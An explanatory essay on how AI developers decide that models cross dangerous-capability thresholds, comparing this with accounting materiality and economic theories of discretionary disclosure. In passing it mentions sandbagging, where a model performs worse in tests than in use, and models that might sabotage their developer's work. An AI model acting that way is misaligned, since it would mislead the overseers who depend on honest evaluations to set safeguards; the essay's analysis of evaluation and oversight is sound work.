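# Self-assessed thresholds in AI safety frameworks and the evidence on discretionary disclosure

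## How AI developers decide that a model has crossed a threshold

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names levels of dangerous capability and sets out the safeguards it will have in place when a model reaches one. A typical level is the ability to help someone with ordinary scientific training make a biological weapon. Each level is called a capability threshold, and the developer's formal decision about whether a model has reached it is called a threshold determination. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now build on these frameworks, as the research centre GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but the company that made a model still usually decides whether it has crossed a threshold.

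An AI developer that finds its model has crossed a threshold may have to spend more on security, refuse some of its customers' requests or hold back a release. The people who weigh the evidence work for the company that would bear these consequences. Managers of publicly traded companies have long been in much the same position. When they discover an error in last year's accounts or a flaw in their financial controls, they have to decide whether it is important enough to report. Accounting and finance researchers have studied those decisions for decades. AI developers have made far fewer decisions about thresholds, and much of the evidence behind them is private, so the older research is useful for predicting how developers will judge.

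### What a framework commits a developer to

The nonprofit evaluator METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists twelve published frameworks, by developers including OpenAI, Microsoft, Naver in South Korea and G42 in Abu Dhabi. In their basic form, the frameworks require that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain protections working before releasing the model or training it further.

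OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows that form most clearly. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be sufficient. In August 2026, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses three risk levels (moderate or lower, high, and critical) with similar consequences. The thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are called critical capability levels. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the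 company added lower "tracked" levels in April 2026, which trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical level.

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time, but it has moved away from this conditional form. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February and now at version 3.4, lists beside each threshold what the company itself plans to do and what every developer at that level should be able to argue about safety. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the industry-wide standard unilaterally, because a developer that paused while others went ahead could leave the world less safe. Some duties still depend on a threshold. A model that passes the threshold for automated AI research counts as "highly capable", and if its public report is heavily redacted, at least one outside reviewer must examine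 the full version. Anthropic also promises to delay development in some situations that depend on what its competitors have.

### From the wording to the verdict

An OpenAI model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Readers have to guess how much help is meaningful and whether a second-year chemistry student counts as a novice. Anthropic's corresponding threshold depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with this kind of background, and Meta's on whether it could "substantially contribute" to an attack.

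A few thresholds come closer to a measurement. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a case where AI brings about a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months, but someone still has to decide what counts as a generation. A developer also chooses which dangers get a threshold (OpenAI took persuasion off its list in 2025), and it can revise a threshold while it is measuring models against it. Anthropic revised its wording for automated AI research in April and again in July 2026, and its wording for novel weapons in May. It made these changes openly. The policy has a change log, and Anthropic also publishes risk reports, periodic documents in which a developer argues how large the risks from all its models are. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the altered thresholds.

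The next step is to test the model, which OpenAI does in two ways. Automated tests, which are light enough to run on every major model, measure proxies for the real danger. For biology, they cover five stages of making a weapon, from idea to release. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the line. "Deep dives" are slower and include expert attempts to misuse the model and studies in a working laboratory. Meta has no fixed set of tests and chooses them according to the model and the state of the research. Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance in October 2024 because such tests can miss new risks or be triggered well below the level that matters, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. These reasons are fair for a young science, but without prespecified tests an outsider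 cannot easily tell whether a company settled on a test before or after it saw the score.

A score also depends on how hard the testers work to draw the ability out of the model, which researchers call elicitation. They can give the model better tools, let it try many times, or retrain it so that it stops refusing. OpenAI says it tests at the highest settings, with a version that almost never refuses and the best supporting software it has, and that it treats any result as a lower bound on what people will later get out of the model. OpenAI also worries about sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a test than it would in use. Anthropic's first policy set numbers, such as spending 1% of computing power on elicitation and leaving a sixfold safety buffer. The 2024 revision replaced them with a general duty to match the effort of likely attackers. Elicitation takes money and staff time,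 and more of it can only make developers more likely to find that the model has crossed the threshold, which is the more expensive outcome for them. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one because the testers may simply have stopped early, whereas a high score shows that the model has the ability unless the answers leaked into its training data.

OpenAI's staff then compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI calls the finding a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Test scores inform it, but the main text of the framework sets no score at which the group must find a crossing, and the group might reasonably set aside a high score on a test it distrusts. The group also recommends safeguards,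 and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees both the group and the leadership.

All four companies make the decision internally. At Anthropic, the company's own experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to guard the company's public mission, receive the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only where the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level, and the Chief AI Officer supervises the Director. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance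 body has to approve a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before a broad release, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies.

If a developer finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it then judges whether the safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's advisory group assesses whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also reserves the right to lower its requirements when a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, that OpenAI discloses the change publicly, and that it stays more protective than the rival. Meta promises to secure the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any model that reaches its critical level, as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

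Developers have discretion over timing. OpenAI tests models before deployment, and during development only if its own forecasts indicate severe risk. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, if a model used only internally poses significantly greater risks than those Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis of it. The 30 days start when the company determines that the model poses such risks, so two months of internal debate beforehand would not breach the deadline.

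Finally, developers choose what to publish. OpenAI reports its results for major deployments, typically in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, and it may redact or summarise them to protect intellectual property or safety. Meta redacts trade secrets and promises to explain why as far as it can. Anthropic gives a longer, non-exhaustive list of reasons for redacting, but since July 2026 it has had to acknowledge each redaction. At least 200 of its employees see the unredacted text, which gives them a chance to object if the public version is misleading.

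### "Shown to have crossed" and "cannot be ruled out"

A company must also decide how sure it needs to be that a model has crossed a threshold, and this choice can reverse the conclusion. For example, a developer might test a new model with 100 questions on laboratory problems. Its experts believe that any model scoring 80 or more could help a novice complete the work, and that any model scoring below 50 could not. They do not know about scores in between, and the new model scores 65.

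At a score of 65, a company that declares a crossing only when the evidence shows one will report that the model is below the threshold, while a company that assumes a crossing unless it can rule one out will apply the safeguards. Under the second policy, called a precautionary designation, the developer acts as if the model had crossed without finding that it has. Both companies can describe the score honestly. If better software might later add ten points to the score, a careful developer can rule out the danger only below 40, so the two standards disagree over a range of 40 points instead of 30.

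Which standard makes sense depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, *C* the cost of the safeguards, and *H* the harm to expect if the model has the ability and goes out unprotected. If the safeguards work, they are worth having whenever

*p* × *H* > *C*, that is, whenever *p* > *C*/*H*.

If the harm would be fifty times the cost of the safeguards, the safeguards are worth applying once the probability that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 2%. Waiting to be 90% sure would make sense only if the safeguards cost nearly as much as the catastrophe. The argument for the precautionary standard is strong for weapons that could kill thousands.

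There are also arguments against the precautionary standard. Safeguards block legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers. As models improve and tests fail to keep up, "cannot be ruled out" becomes true of nearly every new model, so the label no longer separates the worrying ones from the rest. But the standard gives a company a reason to pay for better tests, because weak ones cost it money, whereas a company that must act only on proof benefits from weak tests because they prove little.

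The frameworks are inconsistent about how certain a developer must be that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross one but doesn't specify how certain it must be to conclude that the model has crossed it. From 2024, Anthropic required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the thresholds, which is the precautionary standard. Under its 2026 policy, a risk report discusses whether the company believes the thresholds have been crossed, but the threshold for models that might sabotage their developer's work applies as soon as sabotage is "plausible". Meta counts a model as critical if, among other things, it could bring new catastrophic risks that the company cannot bound with current methods. OpenAI used both standards on its model Astra within four weeks. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*,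 published on 7 August 2026, it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical level, and in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it believed that Astra did.

### Scoring the twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, compares the frameworks of twelve companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team drew up 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They scored each company on every criterion, and for each of the 780 scores they gave the passage it rests on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

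Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so companies could close most of their gap to that score by adopting what a competitor has already written down. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best practices would have scored 75%.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing significant actions such as pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final say or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. On internal oversight, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role. Seven of the twelve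 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

These grades assess documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The paper acknowledges that it scored whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, that the scoring is partly subjective, and that low marks may be natural in so young a field. All 780 judgments are published, so readers can check any score they doubt. Some of the documents have also changed. Meta's newer framework includes a Director of Alignment and Risk, which at least partly answers the complaint about risk officers, although the Director works under the executive who runs the company's AI effort. Some noncommittal wording remains. Anthropic writes in its 2026 policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its firm commitments do not cover.

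### Materiality in law and accounting

Company managers work with a standard, materiality, that is just as vague and much older. Information is material if it is important enough to a reasonable investor that the company must get it right when it reports. The American definition comes from the 1976 Supreme Court case *TSC Industries v. Northway*. National Industries had bought about a third of TSC's shares and put its nominees on the board, which then proposed selling TSC's assets to National. Northway, a shareholder, sued, claiming that the document sent to shareholders before the vote had left out facts about National's control and the terms of the deal.

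The lower court had defined a material fact as one that a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important. The Supreme Court found that standard too easy to meet, and feared that managers afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivia. It instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote, or, put another way, that the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. Changing "might" to "would" makes the standard harder to meet, as does changing "cannot be ruled out" to "shown to have crossed".

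*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with events that may never happen. Basic, an industrial company, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks while it was talking to Combustion Engineering. Shareholders who had sold before the merger sued. Basic wanted a bright-line rule, a fixed test that leaves little to judgment, under which talks would be immaterial until the two sides had agreed on price and structure. The Court refused, reasoning that a test based on a single fact will always treat too much or too little as material. It adopted the test of an earlier appeals court decision, which weighs the probability of an event against its magnitude for the company. Under this test, a one-in-ten chance of a takeover that would raise the share price by half can be material. Probability and magnitude correspond to *p* and *H* above, but the Court spoke of balancing them rather than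 multiplying them, and gave no cutoff. It also noted that a material fact does not by itself create a duty to disclose, and that silence is misleading only where such a duty exists.

By a common rule of thumb, accountants treated an error of less than 5% of net income as immaterial unless it involved something egregious, such as self-dealing by managers. In Staff Accounting Bulletin 99, issued in August 1999, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, accepted the 5% threshold as a first step but not as the whole analysis. Under the bulletin, a smaller error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in the trend, conceals a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, keeps the company within the terms of a loan, raises managers' pay or covers up something illegal. For example, suppose a company reports a profit of $100 million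 that is overstated by $3 million. The error is below 5%, but if analysts had expected $98 million, it hid a failure to meet their forecast and may well be material.

In one respect the two judgments are mirror images. The manager with a $3 million error usually knows its size and has to judge its importance. The AI developer has declared in advance which abilities are important and has to judge whether the model has them, from tests that the company chose and ran. Otherwise the parts correspond fairly well:

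| Part of the judgment | Materiality | Threshold determination |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Would a reasonable investor find this important? | Can the model do what the threshold describes? |
| First numerical screen | 5% of net income | Indicative score on an automated test |
| Evidence beyond the number | Trends, forecasts, loan terms, managers' pay | Expert misuse attempts, laboratory studies, quality of the tests |
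| Handling of uncertainty | Probability weighed against magnitude | Varies: "determine", "believe", "plausible", "cannot rule out" |
| Who decides first | Managers | Executives or an internal committee |
| Who checks | Outside auditors, the SEC, courts | Boards, and outside evaluators in some cases |
| If the answer is yes | Correct or disclose | Add safeguards, delay, or submit to review |

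## Why a firm that knows bad news may stay silent

A manager who privately concludes that an error is important, or an AI developer that privately concludes its model is dangerous, may have some choice about whether to tell anyone. Economists use the term "discretionary disclosure" for reporting that depends on the manager's own choice or judgment. Their theory starts from the result that, under certain conditions, a firm gains nothing by hiding bad news, because everyone assumes the worst about a firm that stays silent. Real firms often stay silent, so later researchers have mostly studied which of these conditions fails and how much silence results.

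### The unraveling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the exact number. The seller can't lie, but he can leave the box unlabelled or write something vague, such as "at least six apples". Grossman reasoned that a box with this label holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same logic, an unlabelled box is empty.

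With many sellers, the argument works in rounds. Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give the example of students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. Suppose that at first only students above 3.8 report their grades. An employer will assume that a silent student has about 2.9, the average of everyone else. Students above 2.9 then do better by reporting, which lowers the average among the silent to 2.45, so students above 2.45 report too. Each round of this process, which economists call unraveling, removes the best of the students who are still silent, until the only ones left have exactly 2.0 and gain nothing by reporting.

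Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. If the buyer acts on what he can infer, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism".

The argument depends on five premises:

- Reporting costs the firm nothing.
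- Whatever the firm reports is true, because others can check it or the law punishes lies.
- The firm has the information, and everyone knows that it does.
- People work out what silence implies.
- Everyone whose opinion matters to the firm agrees on which news is good.

The unraveling argument assumes that firms do not lie, but this constrains an AI developer less than a seller of apples, whose count anyone can check. Grossman set aside claims such as a seller's promise that a product will "make the buyer happy", because no third party can easily verify them. A statement that a model does not give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" is closer to that promise than to a count of apples. A developer with an awkward test result can therefore report a favourable judgment without lying, an option the apple seller lacks. The argument applies better to test scores, which outsiders can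 sometimes reproduce, than to developers' judgments, based on those scores, about whether a model has reached a threshold.

In Milgrom's model, the buyer can also verify the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows, so he always notices when something is missing. Anthropic's duty to acknowledge each redaction in its risk reports brings readers closer to that position, because they learn where information was removed. Readers still can't tell when a developer has run a test and never mentioned it.

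Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. If the salesman has twenty facts and the buyer can absorb five, the salesman reports the five most favorable, and a careful buyer assumes the other fifteen are no better than the worst of those five. Someone who reads only the summary of a long system card is in a similar position.

Grossman concluded that where disclosure is free, the government need not require it. He saw a better case for a legal duty where buyers do not know what to ask, as with the many possible defects of a house. But he worried, much as the Supreme Court had in *TSC*, that a broad duty to reveal every material fact would lead sellers who feared lawsuits to disclose masses of irrelevant detail. He advised "extreme caution" about his conclusion against required disclosure, because the theorem fails once disclosure costs something.

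### Do people distrust silence enough?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unraveling argument in a laboratory game that satisfies the argument's other premises, so the outcome depends on how people interpret silence. One player, the sender, sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either reports it truthfully or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more the closer their guess is, and senders earn more the higher the guess. In theory, senders should report every number except possibly 1, and receivers should guess 1 when the sender says nothing.

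Senders reported high numbers but withheld low ones, because withholding them earned them more. How much they withheld closely followed what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average.

Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. For example, if receivers respond to silence by guessing 3, the average of all five numbers, then senders with a 1 or a 2 gain by saying nothing. The average among silent senders is then 1.5. If receivers guessed 1.5 instead, senders with a 2 would do better to report it, and the unraveling would continue.

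Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion where receivers did not get repeated feedback. Such feedback is often missing in AI safety too. Customers may never learn what a developer's unreported tests found, and serious misuse is so rare that a year without any is weak evidence that a model is safe. Professional investors have more practice and more at stake than laboratory players, so the experiment can't show how credulous they are. However, field studies have also found companies withholding bad news.

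### When reporting has a cost

Reporting can lose a company money even when the report itself costs little to prepare. For example, a company that publishes the profits of each of its divisions shows competitors which market to enter. Accounting researchers call this kind of harm a proprietary cost. In 1983, Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure to the unraveling model.

Suppose that firms' values range evenly from 0 to 1, that each firm knows its own value, and that reporting costs *c*. Investors pay whatever a firm is worth on average, given what they know. A firm worth *x* that reports its value ends up with *x* − *c*, while a silent firm gets the average value of all silent firms. Reporting is therefore worthwhile only above some cutoff *t*. The silent firms range evenly from 0 to *t*, so they are worth *t*/2 on average. A firm exactly at the cutoff must do equally well either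 way:

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*.

If reporting costs 0.2, the cutoff is 0.4 and the worst 40% of firms stay silent. Sensible investors, unable to tell these firms apart, mark each one down from 0.5 to 0.2, the group's average. At that price they do not lose money on average. A firm worth 0.35 would keep only 0.15 if it reported, so it stays silent and accepts a price of 0.2. A firm worth 0.05 is also priced at 0.2, four times its true value. If reporting were free, investors would mark a silent firm down to zero. If the cost reaches 0.5, no firm reports.

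In this model, a small disclosure cost keeps only the firms with the very worst news silent. At a cost of 0.01, the bottom 2% of firms stay silent, so anyone who attributes widespread silence to proprietary costs has to argue that those costs are large. Verrecchia suggested that the cost might shrink as the undisclosed information ages, which would lower the cutoff and lead firms to disclose worse news over time. Zhu says in a set of Stanford slides, *Verrecchia (1983)*, that this could link the model to evidence that companies delay reporting bad results.

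*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) explains Verrecchia's later finding that firms withhold less when their information is more precise, because investors punish silence about precise information more heavily. If the same holds for AI developers, investors will punish a developer less for keeping quiet about a noisy test result than about a clear one, which gives it another reason to be content with weak tests.

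Reporting costs also leave firms worse off on average. In the example, 60% of firms pay 0.2 each to report, an average of 0.12 per firm, and the average price is still 0.5 before that expense. As Smith points out, a firm that could commit in advance to never reporting would do so. Society may prefer that it reports, because the firm's loss from a proprietary disclosure may be a gain to others. For example, if a developer publishes a good method for detecting dangerous abilities, its rivals can use the method on their own models.

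### When the firm may have nothing to report

Managers also withhold information that would be of no use to a competitor, such as a forecast of this year's earnings. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) tries to explain why with a model in which some managers have no news and cannot prove it. Investors can't distinguish these managers from those who are hiding bad news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent without revealing it. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) develops the model further.

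Suppose again that firms' values range evenly from 0 to 1, but now reporting is free and each firm has a probability *q* of knowing its own value. Two groups stay silent. The uninformed firms make up a share 1 − *q* of all firms and are worth 1/2 on average. The informed firms below the cutoff *t* make up a share *qt* and are worth *t*/2 on average. A silent firm is therefore worth, on average,

[(1 − *q*) × 1/2 + *qt* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *qt*].

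An informed firm at the cutoff would get *t* by reporting, so this average must also equal *t*. Multiplying out gives

*qt*² + 2(1 − *q*)*t* − (1 − *q*) = 0,

and the positive solution is

*t* = (√(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)) / *q*.

If three quarters of firms are informed, the cutoff is 1/3. Among 400 firms, for example, 300 are informed. The 100 of those worth less than 1/3 stay silent, along with the 100 uninformed firms. The firms hiding bad news are worth 1/6 on average and the uninformed ones 1/2, so the 200 silent firms average 1/3, which is what a firm at the cutoff would get by reporting.

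If 96% of firms are informed, the cutoff falls to 1/6. Out of 600 firms, 96 now stay silent to hide bad news and 24 because they know nothing. Four in five silent firms are concealing something, compared with half in the previous case, yet hiding bad news still benefits them. The cutoff falls slowly because it depends on the square root of the share of uninformed firms, so reducing that share from 25% to 4% only halves the cutoff. Even when 99% of firms are informed, the worst 9% of those stay silent.

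News from outside a firm can prompt a silent manager to disclose. Jung and Kwon considered what happens when investors independently learn something bad about the firm. If the manager's own information is less bad than investors now fear, he gains by publishing it, but doing so reveals that he had been withholding it.

Smith suggests a rule for choosing between the two explanations. When managers obviously have the information, such as the profits of each division, the cost of disclosure is the more likely reason for silence. When outsiders can't tell whether the information exists yet, as with the results of a drug trial, Dye's model fits better. Tests for dangerous capabilities are like drug trials because outsiders rarely know when a developer ran a test or finished analysing it. Fixed routines reduce this doubt. OpenAI runs its automated tests on every major model and Anthropic publishes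 a risk report every three to six months, so neither could plausibly claim to have no results. OpenAI's deep dives are less routine, so an outsider who hears nothing about one can't tell whether it took place.

These models predict more silence than researchers observe in at least one setting. Smith cites a 2020 study in which Jeremy Bertomeu, Iván Marinovic and Paul Ma estimated how often managers would forecast bad news if the models were right. They found that managers do so more often than the models can explain. The standard models assume that managers care only about the short-term share price, but real managers may also want a reputation for candour or fear that shareholders will sue over late news.

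### Choosing not to find out

In Dye's model, firms are uninformed by chance, but a firm can also choose not to know. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite studied a seller who decides whether to test a product. They found that requiring sellers to publish test results can lead to fewer tests.

Suppose that testing is free and private, and that no law requires disclosure. Buyers cannot tell an untested product from one that failed its test, so they assume the worst of silent sellers, and sellers have to test and publish the results to avoid suspicion. Now suppose that the law requires sellers to publish every test they run, and that all sellers obey. Buyers then know that a silent seller has not tested its product, so they value the product as average, and the seller can leave it untested without arousing suspicion.

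Fewer tests can be a good thing. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers who are free to keep quiet have too strong an incentive to gather information. In the earlier example, buyers value a silent seller's asset at 1/3. A seller who tests the asset can report any value above 1/3 and hide the rest, which yields 5/9 on average. A seller who does not test gets 1/3. The test is therefore worth 2/9 to the seller, even if nobody can use the result to improve anything. Under a duty to publish every test, the asset sells for 1/2 on average whether or not the seller tests it, so the seller has no incentive to run a useless test.

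Shavell distinguished information that only tells people sooner what an asset is worth from information that lets someone make it more valuable. Safety tests produce the second kind, because a company that finds a danger can guard against it and customers can avoid it. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) studied firms that can investigate the risks of their own products. A duty to disclose lets consumers benefit from what firms already know, but it reduces firms' incentive to learn more, because they can't hide a bad result. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better, depending on which effect is larger. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, found the same tension in enforcement, where stricter monitoring reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from looking for information.

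Shavell's argument for mandatory disclosure by sellers also assumes that buyer and seller know equally little before anyone investigates. Bar-Gill and Porat (2020), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, found that without this assumption, a duty to disclose no longer gives the best outcome, and voluntary disclosure is sometimes better. An AI developer knows more than its customers before formal testing starts, because it has watched the model train and has tested the model's predecessors.

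A capability threshold adds another deterrent to testing, because a bad result obliges the developer to spend money. Suppose that a developer sees a 30% chance that its model has a dangerous ability. Safeguards would cost $10 million, and a $1 million test would settle the question. If the developer has to act only on proof, skipping the test costs nothing, while running it costs $4 million on average: $1 million for the test and a 30% chance of paying for the safeguards. If the developer has to act unless it can rule the ability out, skipping the test means paying the full $10 million, so testing saves $6 million on average. In general, with *p* for the probability that the model has the ability, *C* for the cost of the safeguards and *k* for the cost of the test, a developer under the precautionary standard gains from testing whenever

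(1 − *p*) × *C* > *k*.

Testing no longer saves money once the developer is nearly sure that its model needs the safeguards. At a probability of 95%, the test would save an expected $500,000 but cost $1 million, so applying the safeguards without testing is cheapest. The public is protected but learns less about the model. This calculation leaves out reasons to test that are unrelated to thresholds. Engineers want to know what their model can do, and a disaster would hurt the company too.

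A seller's choice of test also affects what buyers learn. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who do not know the quality of their product and can choose how to test it. It finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose, and that a public authority could improve buyers' information by raising the standard for a pass. A threshold determination in an AI safety framework is also a pass/fail result, based on a standard the developer wrote.

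### When good news for one audience is bad news for another

In all of these models, the firm wants to look as valuable as possible. But companies have several audiences, which can react differently to the same fact. In a 1990 model by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton, investors respond to an established firm's good news by bidding up its share price, but a potential competitor takes the news as a reason to enter the market.

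For example, suppose that a firm is worth 100 if its market is strong and 60 if it is weak, and that a new competitor would reduce its value by 30. The competitor enters only if it thinks the chance of a strong market is above 70%. If everyone starts out thinking the chance is 50%, the firm can stay silent whether its market is strong or weak. Investors value it at 80 and the competitor stays away, whereas a firm that announced a strong market would attract the competitor and be worth 70. But if everyone starts out 90% sure that the market is strong, the competitor enters anyway, so silence no longer protects the firm. A silent firm is then worth 66, so a firm with a strong market does better to announce it and be worth 70, and investors can infer that a firm that stays silent has a weak market.

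Another 1990 model, by Alfred Wagenhofer, applies more widely. In it, an outside party can take an action that hurts the firm, and is more likely to do so when the firm's news is better. Smith reports that Wagenhofer found cases where the firm publishes only middling news. It withholds very good news because that would provoke the outside party, and very bad news because that would lower the share price. An observer therefore cannot tell from the firm's silence whether the news is very good or very bad.

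A capability threshold creates a similar conflict. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it believed Astra met its Critical level for cyberattacks, it signalled to customers and investors that the model was powerful, but also to governments that it was dangerous. A developer that declares a crossing gets publicity, but it also has to pay for safeguards and faces extra scrutiny. The news could discourage rivals or persuade them that the capability is within reach.

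Whether a developer gains or loses by disclosing a high rating probably depends on the threshold. Many legitimate customers will pay for a model that is good at finding flaws in software, so a high rating for cyberattacks partly advertises the model. Very few will pay for help making a pathogen, although drug companies do want the related laboratory skills. A finding that a model can automate AI research may excite investors and alarm governments more than either of those ratings. A developer also has more to gain from looking powerful when it is raising money, and more to lose when it faces new legislation.

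Unraveling requires people to agree on what the worst news would be. If a developer says nothing about a threshold, one reader may suspect it is hiding a danger and another that it is hiding a disappointing model, and neither suspicion forces the developer to speak. Wagenhofer's model suggests that the easiest result to publish is one that impresses customers but falls just short of the level that would bring in regulators. A developer desperate for attention might instead declare a crossing on weak evidence. Readers therefore can't tell from a count of declared crossings whether developers are biased, unless they also know what each developer stood to gain or lose at the time.

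## How managers judge whether an accounting error is material

A company that finds a material error in its past accounts must disclose it prominently to investors, but its own managers are the first to judge whether the error is material. The way the company corrects the error shows what they decided. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of these decisions with the size of each error and what the managers stood to lose.

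### Three ways to correct an old error

Under American accounting rules, a company corrects a material error with a restatement. It files a notice with the SEC warning investors not to rely on the old accounts and publishes corrected ones. Deloitte's guide *3.7 Restatements and Corrections of Accounting Errors* lists the other signs investors see: an extra paragraph in the auditor's report, the label "as restated" on the accounts, and an explanation in the notes.

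If managers judge that the error was immaterial to the earlier years, they have less conspicuous options than a restatement, which accountants call a "Big R". The company can change the earlier figures the next time it publishes them and explain the change in a footnote, which is called a revision, or "little r". It can make a catch-up entry, which leaves the earlier figures alone and puts the whole correction into the current year. It may also leave the error uncorrected.

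For example, suppose a company reported a profit of $100 million last year but left out $5 million of expenses, so its true profit was $95 million. This year it earned $100 million. Ignoring tax, investors would see the following:

| Method | Last year's profit in the new report | This year's profit | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | $95 million, "as restated" | $100 million | Public warning, paragraph in the auditor's report, notes |
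| Revision | $95 million, usually unlabelled | $100 million | Footnote |
| Catch-up entry | $100 million | $95 million | Usually a brief note |

The error is 5% of reported profit, which is exactly the threshold in accountants' rule of thumb, so managers could make a case for any of the three. A catch-up entry would show investors a $5 million fall in profit, when profit really rose from $95 million to $100 million.

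The choice between a revision and a catch-up entry also depends on how the error built up. Suppose the company had instead left out $2 million of expenses in each of the past five years. Each year's profit would be wrong by only 2%, but a catch-up entry would take $10 million, or 10%, out of this year's profit. That would distort this year's accounts, so the company can revise the earlier years.

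*The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2019) describes how the food company Sara Lee used catch-up entries to correct $12 million of errors in 2009. When the SEC asked why the company considered the errors immaterial, Sara Lee replied with 13 pages of analysis. The errors exceeded 5% of net income in several periods, but the company argued that they would not have changed a reasonable investor's judgment, and the SEC asked no further questions.

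Revisions have largely displaced restatements. *Assessing Materiality*, a statement by the SEC's then acting chief accountant, reports that revisions rose from about 35% of the two combined in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020 (Munter, 2022). One explanation is that companies improved their controls and made fewer serious errors. In a report on 2009 restatements, the data firm Audit Analytics (2010) noted another view, that companies believed the SEC had relaxed its materiality standard in 2008.

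### One error at more than 250 companies

It is hard to compare managers' judgments when every company has made a different mistake, but in 2005 many companies discovered that they had made the same mistake in accounting for leases. That February, the SEC's chief accountant wrote a letter setting out how companies should account for them. According to Accounting Today's *Lease accounting tempest rages on*, the letter appears to have set off a wave of corrections. Shopping Center Business (2005) reported that more than 200 companies, including Gap and McDonald's, changed their treatment of leases, although the four largest audit firms had accepted the old treatment.

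In *Materiality Decisions and the Correction of Accounting Errors* (2009), Acito, Burks and Johnson studied more than 250 firms that corrected lease errors between late 2004 and mid-2006. Some restated their accounts and others made a catch-up entry. The factors in the SEC's guidance, both numerical and qualitative, explained much of the difference. Annual earnings were the most useful benchmark, and firms were more likely to restate if they had found several errors.

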